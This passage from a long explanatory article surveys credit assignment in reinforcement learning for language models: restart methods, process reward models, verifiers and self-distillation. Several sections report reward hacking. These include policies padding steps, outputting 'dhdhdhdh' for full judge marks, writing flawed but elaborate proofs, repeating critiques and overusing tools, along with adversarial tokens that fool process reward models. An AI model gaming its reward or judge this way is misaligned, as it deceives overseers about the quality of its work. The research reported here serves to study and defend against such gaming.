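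Estimating values this way also takes far more compute on long chains of thought. If a rollout of 20,000 tokens has 200 steps, restarting nine times from each step would produce 1,800 continuations averaging about 10,000 tokens. Assigning credit in that one rollout would therefore take 18 million tokens, or 900 times its length. Zhang adds that the estimates are unbiased only for the exact restart procedure, because feeding the text back in may not reproduce the model's original internal state.

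### Restarting where the model went wrong

Most of those restarts would be wasted, because most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success. In May 2026, Samanta and colleagues, a group mainly at Meta, proposed restarting from a single point in a failed rollout. Of the eight rollouts for each problem, four are ordinary attempts from the beginning and four continue from the restart point. The method compares the continuations with one another, as in GRPO. They share everything before the restart point, so any difference in their results must come from what follows, and the model is trained only on the new part of each.

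The two versions differ in how they pick the restart point. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a step at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) shows the model its failed solution, asks it for the number of the first wrong step, and restarts just before that step. SRPO doesn't need a separately trained model to judge the steps.

Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. SRPO had the best result on seven of the ten benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo. Samanta and colleagues describe RRPO as comparable to GRPO, but its results varied widely. On a test of common sense, RRPO scored 12 points higher than GRPO with Qwen and 15 points lower with OLMo.

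SRPO's largest gains were also on questions unlike its training problems. On physics questions, Qwen scored 45.5% with SRPO and 26.9% with GRPO. But on olympiad problems like those in training, it scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. If better credit for mathematical steps had caused the gains, they should have appeared on the olympiad problems too.

A coding experiment gives clearer support. On 383 programming problems, with some of the tests held back for evaluation, SRPO matched GRPO's pass rates two to three times faster. SRPO generated only 8% more tokens than GRPO, but training took 51% longer because the restarts can't begin until the first attempts have finished. If the speed-up refers to training steps, it falls to between 1.3 and 2 times in actual training time. RRPO took 55% longer than GRPO and performed about the same, so the choice of restart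 point matters more than restarting itself.

The model was not especially good at finding its own mistakes. Judged by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, about half of its restart points came after the real error, so the text it continued from still contained the mistake. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 16.3% of those cases, compared with 28.7% when the restart point came early enough. Success is also rare when restarting from a failed attempt, so between 65% and 88% of the restarted groups, depending on the stage of training, had four identical results and gave no update.

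Better error-finding could therefore greatly reduce the number of samples needed for training. Samanta and colleagues prove, for a simplified algorithm, that knowing exactly where a better step exists reduces the samples needed for an update by a factor of $1/p^2$, where $p$ is the share of points with such a step. If one point in ten has one, the update needs a hundredth as many samples.

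## Judging the reasoning step by step

Critics and restarts both estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, so neither would stop a policy from learning a flawed shortcut that usually produces it. A trainer who wants sound reasoning has to reward it directly, which a process reward does by scoring the intermediate steps of a rollout. Accurate scores also ease credit assignment, because they show where a solution went wrong.

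### Trusting steps instead of results

One argument for process rewards is about safety. *The spectrum* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, compares two ways to build an AI system. A process-based system, which Ought favours, divides a task into parts that people understand, and supervises the reasoning in each part. An outcome-based system adjusts everything together to improve the final result.

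People often trust a result because they understand the steps behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists can't look up the age of the first stone tools, but they can check the reasoning that dates a layer of sediment from the magnetism of its minerals.

Training on steps would let AI help with tasks that have no usable outcome data, such as forecasts decades ahead, government policy and AI safety research. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that without it, AI will improve fastest where feedback is quick, for example at persuading people in short conversations. Training on steps would also remove the incentive to game the outcome measure, which can't fully separate good results from those that only seem good. An AI business adviser trained on returns might learn any trick that raises the reported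 figures. If its training rewards only plans that a human reviewer approves in advance, it gains nothing when a trick later raises those figures.

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that competition favours supervising outcomes. A developer can start with understandable parts and then improve almost any single metric by adjusting them all together, but the individual parts then no longer have clear meanings. This happened in both computer vision and language processing. The idea of supervising process has nevertheless lasted. According to *thoughts on process based supervision*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, the AI strategist Holden Karnofsky got it mainly from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and a newer name for it is MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

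The safety argument depends on keeping outcomes out of the training signal. Calculating step scores from final answers would bring back the outcome measure and the incentive to game it. The argument also depends on having a judge who is hard to fool, because a system can game the approval of steps too.

### Human labels for every step

A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a solution. The OpenAI paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* built one from human judgments. People read solutions to MATH problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one method. For most of the data, they stopped at the first wrong step. The training set had about 800,000 step labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

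A model learns little from labels on obvious mistakes, so the team mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model. Each of these had to contain a mistake that the model had missed. Labelling took place in ten rounds, and the team retrained the model between rounds. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on solutions chosen at random.

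The process reward model was a version of GPT-4 that the team fine-tuned to predict the label at the end of each step. The team scored a solution by multiplying the step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Twenty steps at 98% each give a score of 67%. The team noted that this method is slightly biased against longer solutions. The bias would be severe in a modern chain of thought, because 200 steps at 98% each give a score below 2%.

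To test the process reward model, the team had a generator write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems and picked the solution the model scored highest. That solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final results and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

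The process reward model was used to select solutions, not to train the generator, so it only had to rank the generator's ordinary attempts. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores well, including text unlike anything the labellers saw.

A reward model's weaknesses can show even when it is only used to select solutions. On the easiest problems, the model trained on final results did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores highly. The process reward model did not decline on the same pool, though it missed some mistakes. In one problem, Alice has a bag of five balls, each a different colour. She moves a random ball to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The process reward model accepted a solution that counted only five ways for the bags to end up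 the same, one per colour. There are ten, because after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the colour she moved and can return either.

The team concluded that process supervision has a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. Their evidence supports this for choosing among generated solutions. Whether it also holds for training a policy depends on how accurate the judge remains when the policy is optimised against it.

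### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, especially for hard problems that few people can check. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with automatic labels. A second model, the completer, finished each solution eight times from each step. A step counted as good if at least one continuation reached the right answer. They also described a softer label, the share of continuations that succeed, but trained on the yes-or-no version because it was simpler to implement.

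Such a label measures whether the completer can reach the right answer from a step, rather than whether the step itself is correct. If the completer succeeds from a step with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1-(1-q)^8$. The table applies this formula to four invented cases.

| Step | Completer's success rate | Chance of the label "good" |
|---|---|---|
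| Correct step, easy problem | 90% | over 99% |
| False step that the completer often corrects | 60% | over 99% |
| False step that it sometimes gets around | 20% | 83% |
| Correct step, very hard problem | 1% | 8% |

The softer label has the same weakness, because it ranks both false steps above the correct step on the hard problem. Sampling more continuations would measure a step's promise more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure whether the step is correct.

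A value function estimates the same share of successful continuations, but for the policy instead of the completer. Math-Shepherd is therefore closer to a critic trained in advance than to a human checking each step. It can help with credit assignment, but it would score the flawed shortcut highly, and it does not satisfy the safety argument because every label comes from a final answer.

Training with Math-Shepherd's step-by-step rewards gave modest gains. The open model Mistral-7B rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% when a learned model scored only the whole solution. On school-level problems, it rose from 77.9% to 84.1% with step rewards and to 81.8% with whole-solution rewards. Both rewards came from learned judges, so the experiment does not show whether step scores beat an exact check of the answer. The solutions were also short, at most 512 tokens.

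### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards

Several of the Math-Shepherd researchers worked at DeepSeek, but the company abandoned process reward models while developing R1. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons.

The first is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. OpenAI's team had trained its generator to write one step per line, but a long chain of thought contains guesses, checks and changes of plan. "Suppose $n$ is even" is neither right nor wrong, and a line that restates the problem is correct but makes no progress.

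DeepSeek also found it hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labelling doesn't scale. A wrong step that the model later corrects is especially awkward to score. Penalising the step might discourage exploration, but rewarding only the correction might encourage the model to make mistakes that it can then correct. Zhang found that 32 of 42 papers audited in full had some mechanism for handling steps that are hard to check. In his view, a process reward model's scores remain predictions unless researchers calibrate them against what happens when the reasoning model continues from a step or changes it.

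DeepSeek's last reason was that a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole system. The company still found such models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not useful enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. The appendix has no measurements from the attempt, and DeepSeek cautions that its failure does not prove that the approach can't work.

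This is also why Karpathy, in his interview with Patel, doubted that a second model could score the reasoning steps. Many labs ask a language model to judge partial work, but he estimated that a policy can train against such a judge for only 10 or 20 training steps, not 100 or 1,000.

Karpathy described a run in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score, as if the model had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on such text and happened to give it full marks. Developers can add this string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the retrained judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thought that repeating the process would probably make the remaining weaknesses harder to find.

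That judge graded whole solutions, so the problem is not specific to step rewards. But step rewards can give the policy another way to exploit the scoring. If a trainer adds up the scores, 20 steps scoring 0.9 earn a total of 18, while five equally good steps earn 4.5, so the policy can increase its reward by padding its solution. Rewarding the change in score from one step to the next avoids this, because the changes add up to the final score minus the first one, regardless of the number of steps.

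### What optimisation does to a process reward model

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested open process reward models from two families, Skywork and Qwen. Rewording a solution or changing its length barely affected the scores, as it should. But when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, the Qwen model usually still gave it a high score. The Skywork model detected these mismatches but was weaker at penalising false assumptions planted in the reasoning.

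They then searched for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding 100 tokens raised the average score from the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.24 to 0.95. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and they also worked on solutions to another year's problems. The attack was much less effective on the larger Skywork model, and it lowered the Qwen model's scores. Qwen scores a solution by its worst step, so improving one part does not make up for a failure elsewhere.

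That resistance did not protect Qwen against reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on AIME problems with a process reward model's score as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to style. The policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning when Skywork provided the reward, and to write very little when Qwen did, since a solution with almost no content has few steps that can be wrong.

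The judges gave nearly full marks to answers that were almost all wrong. This is stronger evidence than the low accuracy, because a policy with 1.5 billion parameters has little chance on AIME problems under any reward. The experiment is also a deliberately severe test, since a trainer with checkable answers would normally reward correct answers too.

### Training a judge of whole proofs

DeepSeek returned to learned judges in November 2025 with a system for mathematical proofs, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A proof often has no final answer to check, and the researchers had found that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and failed to notice obvious flaws in them.

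The researchers first trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a grade of 1, 0.5 or 0. Experts graded a sample of proofs, and reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier for matching their grades. But if a proof deserved a 0, the verifier could earn full reward even if the errors it listed were made up. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the grade, and made its score part of the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades were no less accurate. Because the meta-verifier also supplied part of the reward, the higher score may partly reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

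The policy that writes proofs must also grade its own work. If $s$ is the verifier's grade, $s'$ the policy's grade for itself, and $m$ the meta-verifier's score for its self-analysis, a response in the required format earns

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

The table shows the reward when the meta-verifier gives the self-analysis full marks.

| Proof, as the verifier grades it | Policy's own grade | Reward |
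|---|---|---|
| Sound (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed (0) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed (0) | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays better still.

As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier has to improve too. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a problem. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade passed this check, the proof got that grade. If the meta-verifier confirmed no problems, the proof counted as correct. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely, and they agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

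Experts graded the system's final competition proofs, so those results do not depend on the verifier's scores. The system fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It used a great deal of computing power, starting with 64 candidate proofs per problem and checking each one 64 times. Shao and colleagues did not train a matching policy on final answers alone, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the new reward.

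DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids two of the problems that had defeated process rewards in R1. Its verifier judges a finished proof, so nobody has to define a step or assess partial work. To counter reward hacking, DeepSeek retrained the judge, although it had previously counted the need for retraining against process rewards. The policy still doesn't get step-by-step credit, because GRPO applies one number to every token of a response. The verifier also reads only the written proof, not the working that led to it. DeepSeek changed what the reward measures, but supervision remains about as sparse as before.

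Repeated checking works only if the verifier rarely reports errors that aren't there. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of catching a subtle flaw, independently of the others. A flawed proof then passes eight checks 66% of the time but passes 64 only 4% of the time. More checks don't help if the verifier can never detect the flaw. If each check also has an independent 5% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound proof, then a sound proof passes all 64 only 4% of the time, and a system that requires unanimous approval rejects almost everything. The meta-verifier therefore matters more as the number of checks grows.

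*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) combines the same two ideas. Its verifier started from a model with 35 billion parameters and learns from a meta-verifier's scores, and the system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks. On held-out proofs, it scored well above GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, reaching 82.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses. This result measures how well the system judges proofs. Training a policy against the verifier for a long time would be a harder test.

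### How long the gains last

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how reliable a learned judge remains during training. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular question, and the judge, a language model, decides which of them an answer meets. The paper trains policies with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and compares the judges' decisions with those of a separate panel of models.

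With the weak judge, the policy peaked at training step 200 with a score of 0.293. With the stronger one, it was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. Early in training with the weak judge, the panel rejected about 39% of the medical criteria that the judge newly credited the policy with satisfying, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. The pattern was the same for policies of three sizes. The stronger judge gave undeserved credit less often, but still did so throughout training. Both policies kept improving well beyond Karpathy's 10 or 20 steps, so his estimate is too pessimistic for this setting.

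Adding an outcome reward does not always prevent hacking. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents that earn a process reward for each turn and an outcome reward for the finished task. When the two rewards had fixed weights, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Each call might deserve its reward, but together the calls used up the turns the agents needed to finish.

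The remedy was to reduce the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agents kept the habits they had learned from the process reward, and they reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than agents trained with the fixed weight. A process reward used only early in training can therefore have a lasting effect, even after the policy is trained on the outcome reward alone.

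*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same divergence in a model learning to write critiques. Its process reward measured how closely the critiques matched human ones. The first measure was recall, the share of human points that the model covered, which the model raised by writing far too many critiques. A more balanced measure worked until late in training, when the model began repeating identical critiques and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first, which addresses that problem but not other ways of inflating the process reward.

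A judge that rejects good work deprives the policy of some useful rewards, while one that accepts bad work can lead the policy to find that work and produce more of it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies the second problem using a task in which the model had to explain decisions made by rules written as code, so a program could check both the outcome and the reasoning exactly. The researchers trained a policy with 4 billion parameters against seven deliberately weakened checkers, including one that looked only at outcomes and one that relied on a language model. They also scored every rollout with the exact checker, which showed how far the reward differed from the exact checker's score at each training step. Requiring eight approvals for a proof also guards against accepting bad work, but it rejects more sound proofs.

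Exact feedback on intermediate work is available for some programs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a policy with a program verifier, software that tries to prove that code meets a formal specification. When a proof fails, the verifier also reports why, so the reward can depend on more than pass or fail. The policy's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench problems and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof. It also improved on three problem sets it had not trained on, one of them in an unfamiliar proof language. The training still includes an integrity audit that can overrule the verifier, because a verifier proves only what the specification requires, and a program with an empty specification passes without doing anything useful.

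## Learning from an explanation of what went wrong

When a program crashes, the error message usually shows which line failed and why. An outcome reward reduces that message to a 0. Some researchers think this loss of information is the real bottleneck, because the model could learn a great deal from the text but receives only the number.

In October 2025, Karpathy complained that no language model reviewed its own attempts. He told Patel that he expected a major change to training to come from having models do this. But he had read only the abstracts of the papers then coming out, and had not seen anyone show convincingly that the idea worked at the scale of a leading lab. By May 2026, a company was using a version of the idea to train a commercial coding model.

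### A teacher that marks every token

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to predict text that a stronger teacher model generated, so it trains only on situations that arise in the teacher's text. If the student then makes a mistake early in its own output that the teacher would never make, its training does not cover what comes next, and the errors compound.

On-policy distillation has the student write the rollout and the teacher score it, token by token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, from the same month as Karpathy's interview, compares this to a chess coach who grades each of the pupil's own moves. Reinforcement learning gives the pupil only the result of the game, and ordinary distillation has the pupil watch a grandmaster. The score serves as the advantage in a policy gradient:

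$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is $\ln(0.05/0.5)$, about −2.3. If they agree, it is zero. The average advantage over the tokens the student might draw is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student and the teacher. The teacher can score every position in a single pass because the text already exists, and the rollout doesn't have to be finished.

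In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a small Qwen model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. A much larger Qwen model, acting as the teacher, penalises the tokens that begin the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer gets no penalty because it follows predictably from the reasoning before it. The penalties fall near the source of the error, as good credit assignment requires, but the score still measures agreement with the teacher rather than correctness.

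On-policy distillation reportedly needs much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen team, whose starting model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. For a more direct comparison, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher's performance in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute.

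That estimate excludes the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. Thinking Machines argues that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, and that teaching the strategy takes little compute once it has been found. On-policy distillation therefore helps those who already have a better model, but a lab training the world's strongest model has no such teacher. Even a higher-scoring teacher may not be enough. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher must also have a way of thinking compatible with the student's, and abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover.

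### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation uses the same model as student and teacher instead of relying on a stronger teacher. The teacher's prompt contains information the student's does not, such as an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced one such method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

The model first attempts a problem. The environment then returns a text message, for instance that line 73 divided by zero, along with the input that caused the error. The software builds a second prompt containing the problem and this message, and appends the original attempt. The model recalculates how probable each token of that attempt would have been if it had seen the message, without generating any new text. The optimiser then moves the probabilities under the original prompt towards these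 new ones, so that the model behaves more as if it had read the message in advance.

If $x$ is the problem, $f_i$ the feedback on rollout $i$, $r_i$ its reward and $y_{i,<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, the two methods assign these advantages:

$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i,t} = r_i - \text{mean}(r) \qquad\qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_{i,t}(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

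The first is the same at every position, while the second depends on the position and on the candidate token $v$, which can differ from the token the model wrote.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n because Python's range stops just before its end point. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rescores its answer, the probabilities change mainly where the code sets the end of the range. The table uses invented probabilities. For GRPO, it assumes that this attempt failed and that a quarter of the attempts in its group succeeded.

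| Candidate token | Probability before feedback | After feedback | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "return", which the model wrote | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "+" after n, which the model wrote | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.25 |
| Closing bracket after n, which it did not write | 0.05 | 0.85 | +2.83 | none |

GRPO discourages every token in the attempt equally. SDPO leaves the harmless token alone, discourages the one that conflicts with the message, and encourages an alternative. In Sutton's terms, SDPO turns evaluative feedback into instructive feedback.

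The example also shows a weakness, since the rescored probabilities follow the message whether or not it is right. Here, the original answer was correct for the request as written, and the message added a new requirement. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that misleading feedback could prevent the model from learning.

### Where SDPO beat GRPO, and where it lost

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generations.

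Both the text feedback and the finer credit assignment contributed to SDPO's accuracy. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per rollout, its accuracy fell but was still higher than GRPO's. They also compared kinds of feedback partway through training. Accuracy was 39.9% with program output alone, 42.6% with a successful attempt from the same group, and 48.3% with both.

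These scores are weak evidence of performance on new problems. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same 131 problems were used for training and evaluation, with half of the tests held back. GRPO had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but it measures how quickly a model learns to solve a fixed set of problems with each method.

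SDPO can also work without error messages, by using a successful rollout as feedback for failed ones on the same problem. On science and tool-use questions kept out of training, it averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. These averages use the best accuracy each method reached within five hours of training.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: GRPO | Qwen3-8B: SDPO | Olmo3-7B: GRPO | Olmo3-7B: SDPO |
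|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

GRPO won three of the ten comparisons: biology with both models and tool use with Olmo. Chemistry with Olmo accounts for about 70% of SDPO's total lead, and without it the average gain is only about one percentage point.

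The model must also be good enough to use the feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, but SDPO did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Mixing in GRPO's advantage estimates helped the smallest Qwen3 model considerably but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

SDPO has a clearer advantage when every attempt fails. GRPO then has nothing to learn from, but SDPO can still use the error messages, which differ between attempts. Hübotter and colleagues took nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved even in 64 attempts, and trained it on each one separately. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt. On most of the hard problems, the initial model could not produce a solution even with feedback in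 its prompt. Its rescored probabilities were still useful for training, so a teacher doesn't need to be able to solve a problem to help with it.

### Feedback in training but not in use

A model can also learn to revise its work without getting better at the first attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues studied this problem in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (February 2026). A judge wrote a critique of each first attempt, and the model tried again. When they trained on the whole exchange with ordinary reinforcement learning, second attempts improved but first attempts hardly did. This matters because users mostly want a good answer the first time and usually have no critique to offer.

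Their first remedy trains the model to produce the improved second attempt from the original problem alone, without the critique. Suppose two of eight first attempts succeed, and all eight second attempts do. If the trainer compares the second attempts with one another, as in GRPO, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the improvement. Song and colleagues instead use the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline, which gives each second attempt an advantage of 0.75.

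The second attempts come from a different prompt, so an unbiased update would have to multiply together one probability ratio per token. Over a long answer, that product is extremely noisy. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving the product out and accepting some bias. PPO also accepts some bias in exchange for less noise when it relies on a critic.

Their second remedy trains the model to predict the critique. Failed attempts then provide a target at every token, and the model can later generate its own critique when none is supplied. This uses some of the information that a standard policy gradient ignores. Both methods outperformed GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

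Song and colleagues' first method rewards the second attempt only if that attempt turns out well, a safeguard that SDPO lacks. A bad critique may waste an attempt, but the model doesn't learn to follow it merely because it was in the prompt.

### A missing tool

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes using textual feedback in a commercial product. Cursor makes an AI code editor. Its own coding model, Composer 2.5, was released in May 2026 and is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Composer 2.5's training rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

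In Cursor's example, the model tries to call a tool that does not exist, gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on. One bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward, so outcome reward hardly discourages it. Cursor's trainers therefore insert a short hint at the point of the mistake, which begins "Reminder: Available tools" and then lists them. With this hint in its prompt, the model gives the missing tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. The optimiser moves the model towards these probabilities for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole rollout.

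Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication. Its announcement doesn't compare results with and without the hints, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the model's improvement. The same training run still produced reward hacking. Composer 2.5 does show that the technique is practical in a large training run, but the technique falls short of the general review Karpathy wanted because each hint targets a behaviour the developers already know they want to change.

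### Why an informed teacher can give bad advice

A worked solution changes which steps are worth taking, unlike a tool list, which contains only things the model could already have used.

Suppose a student model stops to check a calculation in 30% of rollouts, and that checking raises its chance of success from 50% to 70%. Its average chance of success is then 56%, so the check has a true advantage of +0.14. The teacher, a copy of the model with the solution in its prompt, has little to check. If it gives the same step a probability of only 2%, SDPO assigns the check an advantage of $\ln(0.02/0.3)$, or about −2.7. This trains the student to skip a check that improves its chance of success.

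Kim and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems that it sometimes solved. On its own, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer, including 183 words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With a full solution in the prompt, it wrote about 1,900 tokens, including nine such words. When they used the model with the solution as the teacher in SDPO, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, whereas GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

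To test whether losing expressions of doubt is itself harmful, they trained with GRPO but penalised ten words that express doubt, even in correct rollouts. Answers became shorter and scores fell, although less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that the loss of doubt causes part of the drop under SDPO. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written under an instruction to express no doubt. Qwen3-8B-Base's AIME 2024 score fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, which is equivalent to only four of the test's 30 problems.

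Shorter reasoning is not always worse. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. They also show a GRPO-trained model repeating the same calculation four times and writing that it is going in circles. Kim and colleagues think that whether brevity helps depends on how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, so the model can learn a short routine for each. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, SDPO learned quickly on sets of up to 128 but fell behind GRPO on 512. On separate test problems, GRPO improved as the training set grew, while SDPO stayed below the untrained model even with the full set of about 14,000.

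Longer training can make the harm worse. *DemoPSD* (2026) cites a proof that the student can never fully match a teacher whose prompt contains the solution, because the student lacks the information that the teacher's predictions depend on. Early in training, the useful part of the signal dominates. Later, the remaining gap between student and teacher pushes the student to memorise links between particular problems and their solutions. In the coding experiments, a slowly updated teacher did slightly better than a fixed one, but in Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiments, it made the answers even shorter and the scores lower.

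### Checking whether the scores mean anything

*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a self-distillation score need not agree with an advantage. The score measures how much a token's probability changes when the prompt contains more information, whereas an advantage measures a change in the chance of success.

If one prompt amounted to "this attempt will succeed" and another to "this attempt will fail", then by Bayes' rule the difference between a token's log-probabilities under the two would equal the token's effect on the log-odds of success. This holds only if the probabilities under each prompt match those in the model's actual successes and failures, which written advice doesn't guarantee. Such advice may also change the wording, format or length that the model prefers.

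The exact advantages of the tokens in a rollout add up to the final reward minus the chance of success at the start. Their sum, and therefore their average, is positive for every correct rollout and negative for every wrong one. So if the average token score cannot separate correct rollouts from wrong ones, the scores are not measuring advantage.

Nguyen and colleagues applied this test to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on AIME 2025. An outside model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one for each rollout, and the score compared the token probabilities under the two explanations. A correct rollout scored higher than a wrong one 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. An outside judge with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs contained the necessary information, but the token probabilities did not reflect it.

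They then added these scores to the outcome advantage in five ways. Final accuracy was between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for GRPO alone. These experiments show that adding dense credit to a working outcome reward can greatly reduce accuracy, though they did not test SDPO itself.

SDPO passed the same test when they used it to train Qwen3-8B on biology questions and gave the teacher the correct answer. The scores ranked correct rollouts above wrong ones 81% to 92% of the time, and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose by 27 to 28 percentage points. Passing the test is a minimum requirement and does not show that SDPO was the better choice, since biology is the subject where GRPO beat it with both models in the earlier comparison.

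### When one solution crowds out the others

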